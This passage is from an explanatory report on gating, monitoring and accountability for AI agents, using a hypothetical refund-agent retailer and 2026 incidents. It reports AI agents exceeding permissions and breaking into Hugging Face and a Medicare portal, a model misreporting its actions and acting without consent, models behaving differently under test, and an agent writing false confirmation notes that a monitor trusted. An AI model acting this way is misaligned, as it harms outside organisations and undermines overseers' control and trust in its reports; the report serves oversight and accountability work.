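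A smaller test would be cheaper but would often reject the better version. By the rule of three, 1,500 returns without a mistake would also suggest an error rate below 0.2%, but a version with an error rate of 0.05% would fail that test more than half the time. Working out the correct answers for 10,000 returns, at a minute each, would take about 167 hours and cost $3,300, less than two days of alert review. The retailer could use the same returns to test later versions, as long as the product team did not tune the agents to them.

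The rule about exceptions matters most when a launch is late. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* story, describes two employees who warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. OpenAI's spokesperson said it takes security concerns seriously. A rule requiring a written exception would have made an executive sign for the risk, though it would not have guaranteed a better decision.

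### From approving a use to approving a payment

The retailer needs gates at six points. The first is approval of the use itself, which should come before anyone builds an agent. Partnership on AI considers a use high-stakes if the agent's messages could make the company legally liable, and it sees more risk in agents that keep a memory between sessions or choose their own combinations of tools. The retailer might therefore approve agents for ordinary returns but leave complaints about injuries from faulty goods to its staff.

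Limits on permissions come next, and they hold however the agent behaves. For example, the rule that compares tracking numbers with orders belongs in the payment system, where the agents cannot bypass it. That rule might not have stopped the boots refund, because the visible mismatch there was in the names.

Tests before release should check whether the agent completes the whole task correctly, follows company policy and uses its tools properly, as IMDA recommends. The tests also need checking, since OpenAI's 2026 audits of coding benchmarks, which are standard problem sets used to compare models, found many faulty tests. If 2% of the "correct" answers in the retailer's replay were wrong, a perfect agent would appear to make 200 wrong payments and would fail, while an agent that repeated the original clerks' mistakes would pass. The retailer should therefore have a person check each return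 where the agent's answer differs from the recorded one.

A version that passes can start with a small share of the work. If a faulty version got one payment in ten wrong, it would make 1,000 wrong payments on its first day in full use, but only ten if it handled 1% of payments. Staff could check all 100 of the new version's daily payments against the carrier's records, since complaints would arrive too late to be much help. At three minutes each, the checks would take five hours and cost $100 a day. A week of checks would probably expose a version as bad as the old one, which would make about seven mistakes in 700 payments, but it would not be enough to prove an error rate of 0.2%.

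Any later change can make earlier evidence out of date. IMDA advises organisations to manage changes carefully because a small one can have an outsized effect in a complex system. The retailer should rerun its replay when the product team edits the agents' instructions, when the returns policy changes, and when a supplier updates a model. Updates from suppliers are easy to miss. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* examined more than a million technology changes that a sample of British financial firms made in 2019 and found that most of the firms did not effectively track changes made by other companies. Such changes caused 22% of the incidents at outside suppliers that firms reported to the regulator that year.

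The last gate applies to individual actions that nobody can easily reverse. The agents may pay refunds of up to $500, and a person must approve anything larger. The retailer could make smaller refunds reversible by holding each payment for a day, which would give reviewers time to stop any that the monitor flags. Honest customers would wait a day longer for their money, and the delay would not stop a refund like the one for the coat, which raised no alert.

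### The update that crashed eight million computers

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that had passed an automated check, and it crashed computers around the world. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* puts the number at more than 8 million Windows systems. The update was for the company's Falcon sensor, a monitor that watches a computer for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensor new patterns to look for.

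CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of pattern that was defined with 21 pieces of information when the sensor supplied only 20. For almost five months this did no harm, because the patterns accepted any value for the 21st piece and the sensor never had to read it. The 12 automated test cases also accepted any value there, so they didn't reveal the mismatch. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a pattern that required a particular value for the 21st piece. The validator, a program that checks patterns before release, had approved it because the program was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. When sensors tried to read the missing value, they read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

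CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the pattern based on tests it had run in March, trust in the validator's checks, and the success of earlier patterns. Only the validator had checked the new pattern, and it was built on the mistaken assumption it needed to catch.

A gradual rollout would have limited the damage even with the faulty check. New versions of the sensor software went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, but new patterns did not go through those stages. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. If it had started with 1% of the affected computers and noticed the crashes before continuing, about 80,000 would have failed instead of 8 million. The company now releases patterns in stages, with a waiting period at each stage, and its tests require a particular value in every field.

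The retailer's monitor can cause trouble in the same way. If a new version wrongly blocked every refund, customers would wait for their money even though the agents were working correctly. The head of risk should therefore put every update to the monitor, even one the supplier calls routine, through the same gates as updates to the agents.

### What a gate does to the alerts

Suppose the retailer's gates remove 80% of harmful actions, so the agents take 20 a day instead of 100. With the same monitor and a threshold of 70, misses fall from five a day to one. The monitor flags the other 19, but it still raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless actions, or about 1,000 a day. Reviewers receive about 1,019 alerts a day, of which fewer than 2% are real.

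Reading the alerts takes 85 hours instead of 91, so an 80% reduction in harm reduces the number of reviewers the retailer needs only from 12 to 11. The work also becomes more discouraging, because 98% of the alerts are now false alarms and each reviewer finds fewer than two real problems in a shift, down from about eight.

This can cancel much of the gate's benefit. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 10% of real alerts before the gate, about 15 harmful actions got through each day, including the five misses. With the gate, about three get through if reviewers stay equally careful, but between 10 and 11 do if they become so used to false alarms that they dismiss half of the real alerts. The retailer would be worse off than before only if reviewers dismissed more than about 71% of real alerts.

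The threshold therefore needs review after any effective gate is added. The table uses the monitor's earlier error rates, on the assumption that they are the same for payments as for other actions.

| Gate and threshold | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Hours of review | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, 70 | 1,094 | 8.7% | 91 | 5 |
| Gate, 70 | 1,019 | 1.9% | 85 | 1 |
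| Gate, 90 | 116 | 14% | 10 | 4 |
| Gate, 70 for payments and 90 for everything else | 209 | 9% | 17 | 1 |

If the retailer raised the threshold to 90 for all actions, it could manage with two reviewers and would still miss fewer harmful actions than it did before the gate. A finance director would like this option, but it would use most of the gate's benefit to save on wages instead of preventing harm. Three more customers a day would lose money than at a threshold of 70.

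Separate thresholds work better. They require three reviewers and miss only one harmful action a day, and about one alert in 11 is real, as before the gate. But the retailer should not dismiss the other nine reviewers at once, because its agents run all night, people fall ill, and the figures depend on the assumption that only payments cause harm. Reviewers could spend some of the spare hours on planted cases, which become more useful as real ones become rarer. Staff would now have to check about 30,000 unflagged payments, instead of 6,000, to have a 95% chance of finding one missed payment by random sampling.

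For misses to fall from five to one, the gate must also remove the same proportion of the errors the monitor would miss as of the errors it would catch. It may not, because engineers write tests for the mistakes they can imagine, and the monitor's designers probably imagined many of the same ones. If the monitor would have flagged all 80 of the prevented actions, the five misses would remain, and its miss rate would rise to 25% even though nobody had changed it. The head of risk should measure that rate again whenever a gate changes what the agents do.

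### Whether approval from outside the team helps

Many companies require a committee or a senior manager outside the team to approve each software change, but the evidence for this gate is weak. DORA, a research programme that studies how organisations deliver software, found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with a lower rate of failed changes (*Streamlining change approval*). The reviews did slow teams down, which led them to release larger batches of changes less often, and larger batches tended to fail more.

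The researchers who started DORA had put this more strongly in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, they reported no correlation between outside approval and failure rates, and called such approval worse than having no approval process at all. The missing correlation doesn't establish that it is worse, because companies with fragile systems may demand more approvals when their changes often fail, which could hide a real benefit.

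The FCA's review of financial firms raises similar doubts. The firms' change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they considered, and some boards rejected none in 2019. Yet 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Major changes are harder, so they might have failed more often without the boards, and teams may have withdrawn their worst proposals before the meeting. But if a board never rejects anything, its chair has little evidence after a failure that the board scrutinized changes. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, which agrees with DORA's findings. It also found that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old did better than those with newer ones.

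These findings are evidence against meetings where people far from the work read a description of a change. They apply much less to a gate like the retailer's, where the decision depends on how many wrong payments the agents made. DORA recommends automated tests, review by a colleague, and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. The chief operating officer could follow this advice by letting a second engineer approve small edits that pass the replay. She would then have time to examine changes that let the agents pay larger sums or use new tools.

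In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that Amazon now required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon's retail website had suffered four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, described an internal email that reportedly outlined a plan for such a rule, but added that Amazon denied requiring the approval. Amazon also published a statement calling reports of new approval requirements false. The email may have described a plan that the company dropped. Because Amazon disputes the reports, it is not a reliable example of a company that adopted the rule.

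Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer might have caught this if she knew the wiki was out of date. But Amazon also said that its systems had allowed one team's error to have a wider effect than it should have. Tighter permissions would address that problem no matter who approved the change.

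### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of internal tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more inclined to proceed without the user's permission, sometimes by using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

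The retailer's gate could miss a decline like this. If the current agents made five wrong payments in the replay and the new ones made 12, the new ones would still pass. The retailer should therefore compare each version with the one it would replace, as well as with a fixed limit. It should also check that the agents describe their own work accurately.

OpenAI divides release decisions among several bodies. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. OpenAI writes that the advisory group "may" review the company's judgements about whether the protections are sufficient,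 which leaves unclear how many the group reviews.

OpenAI also wants a gate during training, since the Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do harm before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

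As 卜 describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the proposal specifies most of the parts of a gate. The evidence covers the model's training, the isolation of its test environment and live monitoring. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team running the training must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The proposal is less definite about the threshold, since the reviewers have to judge what counts as "acceptably safe".

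A company could still treat these checks as a formality. A dissenting report is of little use if its writer wants a promotion from the person whose argument she is criticizing, and an executive who wants the model finished may never use his veto. The advisory boards in the FCA's review presumably had the power to reject changes too. The retailer could test its gate by submitting deliberately faulty agents without telling the people who run the replay. If they approved them, the chief operating officer would learn that the gate can miss faults, which signed forms might not show her.

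### Behaviour that no test covers

Customers can write anything to the refund agents, so no set of 10,000 past returns can include every situation the agents will meet. A customer may send back two coats in one parcel or enclose a letter that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI asks developers to track this in its guidelines, according to 卜.

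This is a good reason to doubt a release decision that depends on tests alone, but it applies less to the other gates. A payment system that refuses mismatched tracking numbers will refuse them even in situations nobody foresaw. A gradual rollout exposes the agents to real customers while mistakes are still few. OpenAI relies on several layers for the same reason. During training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, it depends more on isolation and monitoring than on the model behaving well.

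Some risks will remain after every gate, so the retailer needs to be able to stop the agents quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a control at OpenAI that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. The retailer's agents would take only about 40 actions in that time.

### What delay costs

Delaying a better version also harms people. If the retailer's reviewers stay equally careful, each week of waiting for approval results in about 81 more wrong payments for customers, worth about $14,600. A retailer that took two months to approve an improvement for safety reasons would need a strong justification for the delay.

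The retailer's gate has an exception for urgent repairs, which need a faster route. The FCA found that 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly less than the rate for all changes, which suggests that faster changes need not be careless. It cautions that firms may not have recorded a new incident when one was already open for the problem they were fixing. It also found that some firms classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies. The retailer should count its exceptions, because a team that asks for one every month is using them to avoid the gate.

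AI developers face much larger burdens. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and its new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors.

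InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, to have every developer pass the same gates. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to exceed a set level of capability. For the first level, the evidence would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Common gates would remove much of the disadvantage that cautious developers face, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce them. They also need evidence that someone other than the company can check. The suggested measure of capability is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify the figures that OpenAI has published for its own models.

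### What the approver answers for

The chief operating officer remains answerable for her decision after the agents go live. She accepted an error rate of up to 0.2%, which allows as many as 20 wrong payments a day, or 7,300 a year. She must be able to explain why that rate was reasonable and how she expected the monitor and the reviewers to deal with the wrong payments. She does not have to explain each one, because the head of refunds is the first to answer to customers.

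Her responsibility beyond that depends on the information she had. If the replay showed that the agents handled mismatched names badly and she approved them anyway, she must justify the boots refund. If the replay included no such returns, its designers must explain the omission, and she must explain why she did not ask what it left out. If the chief executive granted an exception, he is responsible for the risk he accepted.

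Her approval also covers only the system she approved. If the product team rewrites the agents' instructions in March, January's test results no longer apply to the agents making payments. The head of refunds should then have the new version tested or stop it.

OpenAI's guidelines for training are similar. The senior people in charge of a run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The company must also have a plan for pausing the affected runs immediately if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case. The retailer's chief operating officer should have the same duty. If she learns that the log has no tracking numbers and lets the agents keep paying, she is making a new decision, which she can't defend with the tests that justified running the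 agents in the first place.

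## Who reports, explains and pays after a failure

The customer who is missing $180 needs someone to tell her what happened, explain why and repay her. Nobody can do this until someone notices the mistake. In 2026, AI developers faced the same problem when agents they were testing broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI told one victim about a day after it worked out what had happened, but took four weeks to tell another.

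### The break-ins of 2026

The two best-documented cases involved OpenAI's agents. In June, one entered an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. In July, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | The earliest of several misconfigured tests in which its models broke into real organisations |
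| Late May | Hugging Face | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 18 June | Medicare | An OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal |
| 27 June | Hugging Face | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 11 July | Hugging Face | The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
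| 20 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI told the public |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Anthropic disclosed its break-ins |
| By 12 August | Medicare | OpenAI recorded the breach internally |
| 26 August | Hugging Face | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports |
| 10 September | Medicare | OpenAI e-mailed the agency that runs the portal |
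| 24 September | Medicare | Australia's prime minister told the public |
| 6 October | Medicare | An OpenAI executive apologised at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | Medicare | Australia accepted 18 recommendations from a review |
| 16 November | Hugging Face and others | California sued OpenAI |

Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. Its models had broken into three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic found the break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, and some may have gone unnoticed for up to three months. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

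OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the attack on Hugging Face led it to search its old records. Similarly, when one customer complains about a coat, the retailer should search for similar refunds without waiting for other customers to write. If a contractor runs the retailer's agents or tests, the contract should require the contractor to report any failure immediately, since the contractor may be the only party that sees it.

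### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

Several groups at OpenAI each knew part of what had happened. One team saw the unauthorised messages in late May. In June, staff responding to the monitoring tool's alert traced it to agents using the same message board and decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, the security team opened an incident after heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. The team repaired the service and the tests resumed. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

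Another alert, on 19 July, finally led OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests. By then, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had caught the intruders itself and reported them to law enforcement. It also announced the attack before OpenAI, the company responsible, knew that its agents were involved.

This case combines a miss with an alert that nobody acted on. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests, so whoever decided which tests to cover should explain the miss. The on-call staff should explain why they let the test continue on 27 June. If nobody had told them what their colleagues saw in May, their decision would be easier to excuse, and it would matter more who should have passed the warning on.

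OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. It also requires its reasoning monitors to run during all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Both changes address the failures it found. OpenAI described roles and teams but did not name the people who made the earlier decisions.

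### Twelve weeks from a breach to an e-mail

News of the Medicare breach took much longer to reach the victim. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it retrieved some non-public files as well as public ones. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government released after a senator's request.

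OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. It waited another 29 days before it e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It sent the e-mail at 2.42 a.m. to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Agency staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox.

Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard about it on 19 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard the same day, after a minister's adviser suggested informing it "as we will get asked when they were advised". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public five days later. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he called the breach "obviously unacceptable",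 while his deputy, Richard Marles, stressed that its impact was relatively minor.

Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the e-mail, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then, OpenAI had held a record of the breach for about three weeks. The meeting shows that the company had a better way to reach the government than a public inbox, though the timing does not establish that Altman knew about the breach.

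At the October hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people, but had since learned that it was better to give them partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without the e-mail.

The original reason for waiting was weak. To start work, Services Australia needed to know only that an agent had entered the portal and how to contact OpenAI. It closed the portal five days after the e-mail arrived, so it could probably have closed it in August. While OpenAI checked its facts, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it.

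Outsiders can use the e-mails to follow the government's delay almost hour by hour. For OpenAI's 29 days, the public has mainly Kwon's explanation, and outsiders cannot easily check whether staff spent the time investigating or arguing about what to disclose.

### What a deadline for reporting would change

The Australian review's third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not release the review's findings. Its acceptance doesn't create a duty to report, because the recommendation is only to consider one. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no start date. The government also plans a regulator with the power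 to penalise companies, and officials will examine whether to make it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from causing harm.

The European Union's data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after becoming aware of it. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached personal data, but a similar limit for AI incidents would have required a report by about 15 August. That would have cut 26 days from the 84-day gap between the breach and the e-mail. Faster monitoring would have been needed to shorten the 55 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because the 72 hours begin only when a company knows about a breach.

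A deadline could even discourage companies from looking for failures, if they face penalties only for those they find and report late. The Australian government expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, which would reduce this problem. It should also ask what a company did to find failures. Otherwise a developer that never searched its old records could look better than OpenAI, which had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by October and was spending over $500,000 a day on its search.

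### What outside investigators could examine

Three outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. Two came from METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

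The investigation concentrated on the agents, as its title suggests, and covered 26 June to 13 July. It left out the warning in late May and the response after 19 July, when much of the human responsibility arose. One reader on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for its restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The comparison is useful because crash investigators can question the airline's managers as well as study the wreckage.

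METR wants more access in future. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR considers necessary, including complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to run the models involved and reproduce what they did. METR also suggests that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. Similarly, the retailer could tell the customer today that her money went to the wrong account and explain next week how that happened.

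California has found it harder to obtain records. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state and published detailed reports. A court can settle the dispute by comparing what the state requested with what it received.

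### Whether anyone was held to account

No company, court or regulator appears to have publicly held a named individual to account for these incidents. California's suit names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the suit also lists 100 "Does", legal placeholders for parties the state may name later. These could in theory include executives.

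The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its tests and created a public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models without proper oversight, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even if that is a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, it is a poor defence for letting the test continue on 27 June.

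California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each of the two companies would owe $200,000, less than half of what OpenAI was spending each day on its search. The final sum could be far larger, because the court may count violations differently and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the claims, so the companies could also owe nothing.

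Australia's federal police had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Marles had said the breach raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics writes that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences, but apparently no court has considered the question.

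Kwon answered for OpenAI in public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he began with an apology and that Altman declined to appear. Kwon gave reasons for the delay and accepted that they were not good enough, which is more than many companies offer. But a spokesman can apologise for a decision someone else made. If the retailer had sent its head of communications to apologise for the missing $180, nobody would have asked the chief operating officer why she chose a threshold of 70.

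Blaming an on-call engineer would have been no better, because it could have hidden other people's decisions, as blaming the operators did at Three Mile Island. It would be more useful if OpenAI identified the executive who decided where its monitors ran, and that executive explained the decision to the people affected. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* now advises organisations to name an executive accountable for the risks of their own AI use.

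### Paying the customer

A company that uses an AI system to deal with customers usually has to pay for the system's mistakes, at least initially. The best-known example is Moffatt v. Air Canada, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that a traveller could buy a full-price ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website gave the correct rule, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

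Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal said this suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

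Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal did not need that information because the screenshot showed the false promise. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would fit the coat case well. The customer has a receipt for the parcel and a bank statement showing no refund, so she needs no records from inside the retailer.

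California bars a similar excuse by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They are not automatically liable, and can still argue that their system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly or wholly at fault.

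Under such a law, the retailer could not defend itself in court by saying that its agent had acted on its own. It could argue that the confusion over the coat was unforeseeable, but that would be hard to defend because its own figures show that it expected the monitor to miss five harmful actions a day.

### Injury, damage and the burden of proof in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies, through each member state's laws, to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as the missing $180.

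Suppose instead that the retailer sells internet-connected heaters, which an AI agent can restart when customers complain. A heater in Lyon switches itself off because of a fault. The agent restarts it, the monitor raises no alert, and a fire destroys the customer's furniture. She can claim against the agent's manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, but she must prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

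An ordinary customer cannot inspect an AI agent, so the directive helps her with the evidence:

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely. The court then presumes it.
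5. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

These rules give a manufacturer a strong reason to keep good logs. Records showing that the agent never sent the restart command may end the case. If the manufacturer has no useful records, the customer may persuade the court that the system is too complex for her to prove more, and the manufacturer will have little evidence to answer her.

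In many member states, the manufacturer can also defend itself by arguing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence depends on what anyone could have discovered. Even if Matthias is right that nobody can predict a learning machine, the defence should fail if a test that restarted a faulty heater would have exposed the problem.

More than one company may be liable. A model developer can be liable if a defect in its model made the agent defective. A monitor built in by the agent's manufacturer is a component of the agent, but if the retailer bought the monitor separately, the customer would probably have to show that the monitor itself was defective. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the customer can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies must then divide it among themselves.

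### An agent, a monitor and a model from different companies

Now suppose the retailer bought its refund agent from one company and its monitor from another, and the agent runs on a third company's language model. After the model developer releases an update, the agent begins to mix up customers who share a surname, but still writes "order match confirmed" in each record. The monitor relies on that note and raises no alert. This adds 50 wrong payments a day for 20 days.

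The 1,000 payments of $180 each total $180,000. The retailer repays every customer and recovers $60,000 from people who received money by mistake. It wants its suppliers to cover the remaining $120,000.

Under American product liability law, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. For example, a company that only supplied sound bolts for a bridge is generally not liable if the bridge was badly designed.

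Anita Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that this rule assumes fixed components that somebody chose in advance. An AI agent may choose another company's agent while working. A court would then have to decide whether the first agent's developer had "assembled" a product that included a part the developer never selected.

The retailer's case is easier, because people chose the agent, the monitor and the model. But unlike a bolt, the model changed after they chose it. If the agent had also consulted a fourth company's address-checking agent that it had found by itself, the retailer might not know whom to sue.

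Srinivasan finds a similar problem in the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' actions. The rule requires that someone authorised the work, and she thinks the chain of authority breaks when agents from different companies delegate to one another. The problem should not affect the customer's claim against the retailer, but it matters when the retailer tries to pass the loss on.

She also writes that AB 316 does not specify which of three companies is barred from blaming the AI's autonomy. But the law covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system, so all the suppliers would arguably lose that defence. AB 316 does leave open how a court should divide the loss among them.

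Suppose a court assigned half of the $120,000 to the agent's developer for accepting the update without testing it. It assigned 20% to the model developer for announcing the update without mentioning the change, 10% to the monitor's supplier for trusting the agent's note, and 20% to the retailer for leaving tracking numbers out of the log. The retailer would bear $24,000 and could claim the remaining $96,000. Suppose also that the monitor's supplier, which owes $12,000, has gone bankrupt.

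Srinivasan suggests that lawmakers choose among several ways to allocate such losses. Under joint and several liability, the retailer could collect all $96,000 from the agent's developer, and the developer would then have to recover what it could from the others. Under proportional liability, the retailer would collect $84,000 and lose the bankrupt supplier's share. Lawmakers could also have the law presume that the developer of the agent that coordinated the work is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise.

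The presumption helps in cases like this one because the agent's developer is well placed to record what its agent received and passed on, and would need those records to shift any of the loss. But the presumption could be harsh on a small developer whose agent relied on a large company's faulty model, especially if the large company held the evidence.

Most of this may depend on the contracts rather than on a court. American courts usually leave purely financial losses between businesses to contract law, and software suppliers often limit their liability to the fees paid over about a year. If each of the three suppliers limited its liability to $10,000, the retailer could recover at most $30,000, whatever shares an expert worked out. The retailer should compare those limits with its likely losses before it signs.

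### The records each party would need

To find out where the first error occurred, an investigator needs a record of every handoff between systems. Srinivasan wants regulators to require these records, with details such as which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company developed it. She also wants each agent to have a verifiable identity, like the one IMDA recommends, that links it to its developer.

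| Party | What it would want to show | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | She returned the coat and received no refund | The carrier's receipt, her messages and her bank statement |
| Retailer | Which system failed first, and that it acted promptly | Payments, tracking data, complaints, contracts and system versions |
| Agent's developer | What its agent received and passed on | The input and output at each handoff, the model version and test results |
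| Monitor's supplier | What its monitor could and could not have detected | The records it received, its scores, the threshold's history and the miss rate it disclosed |
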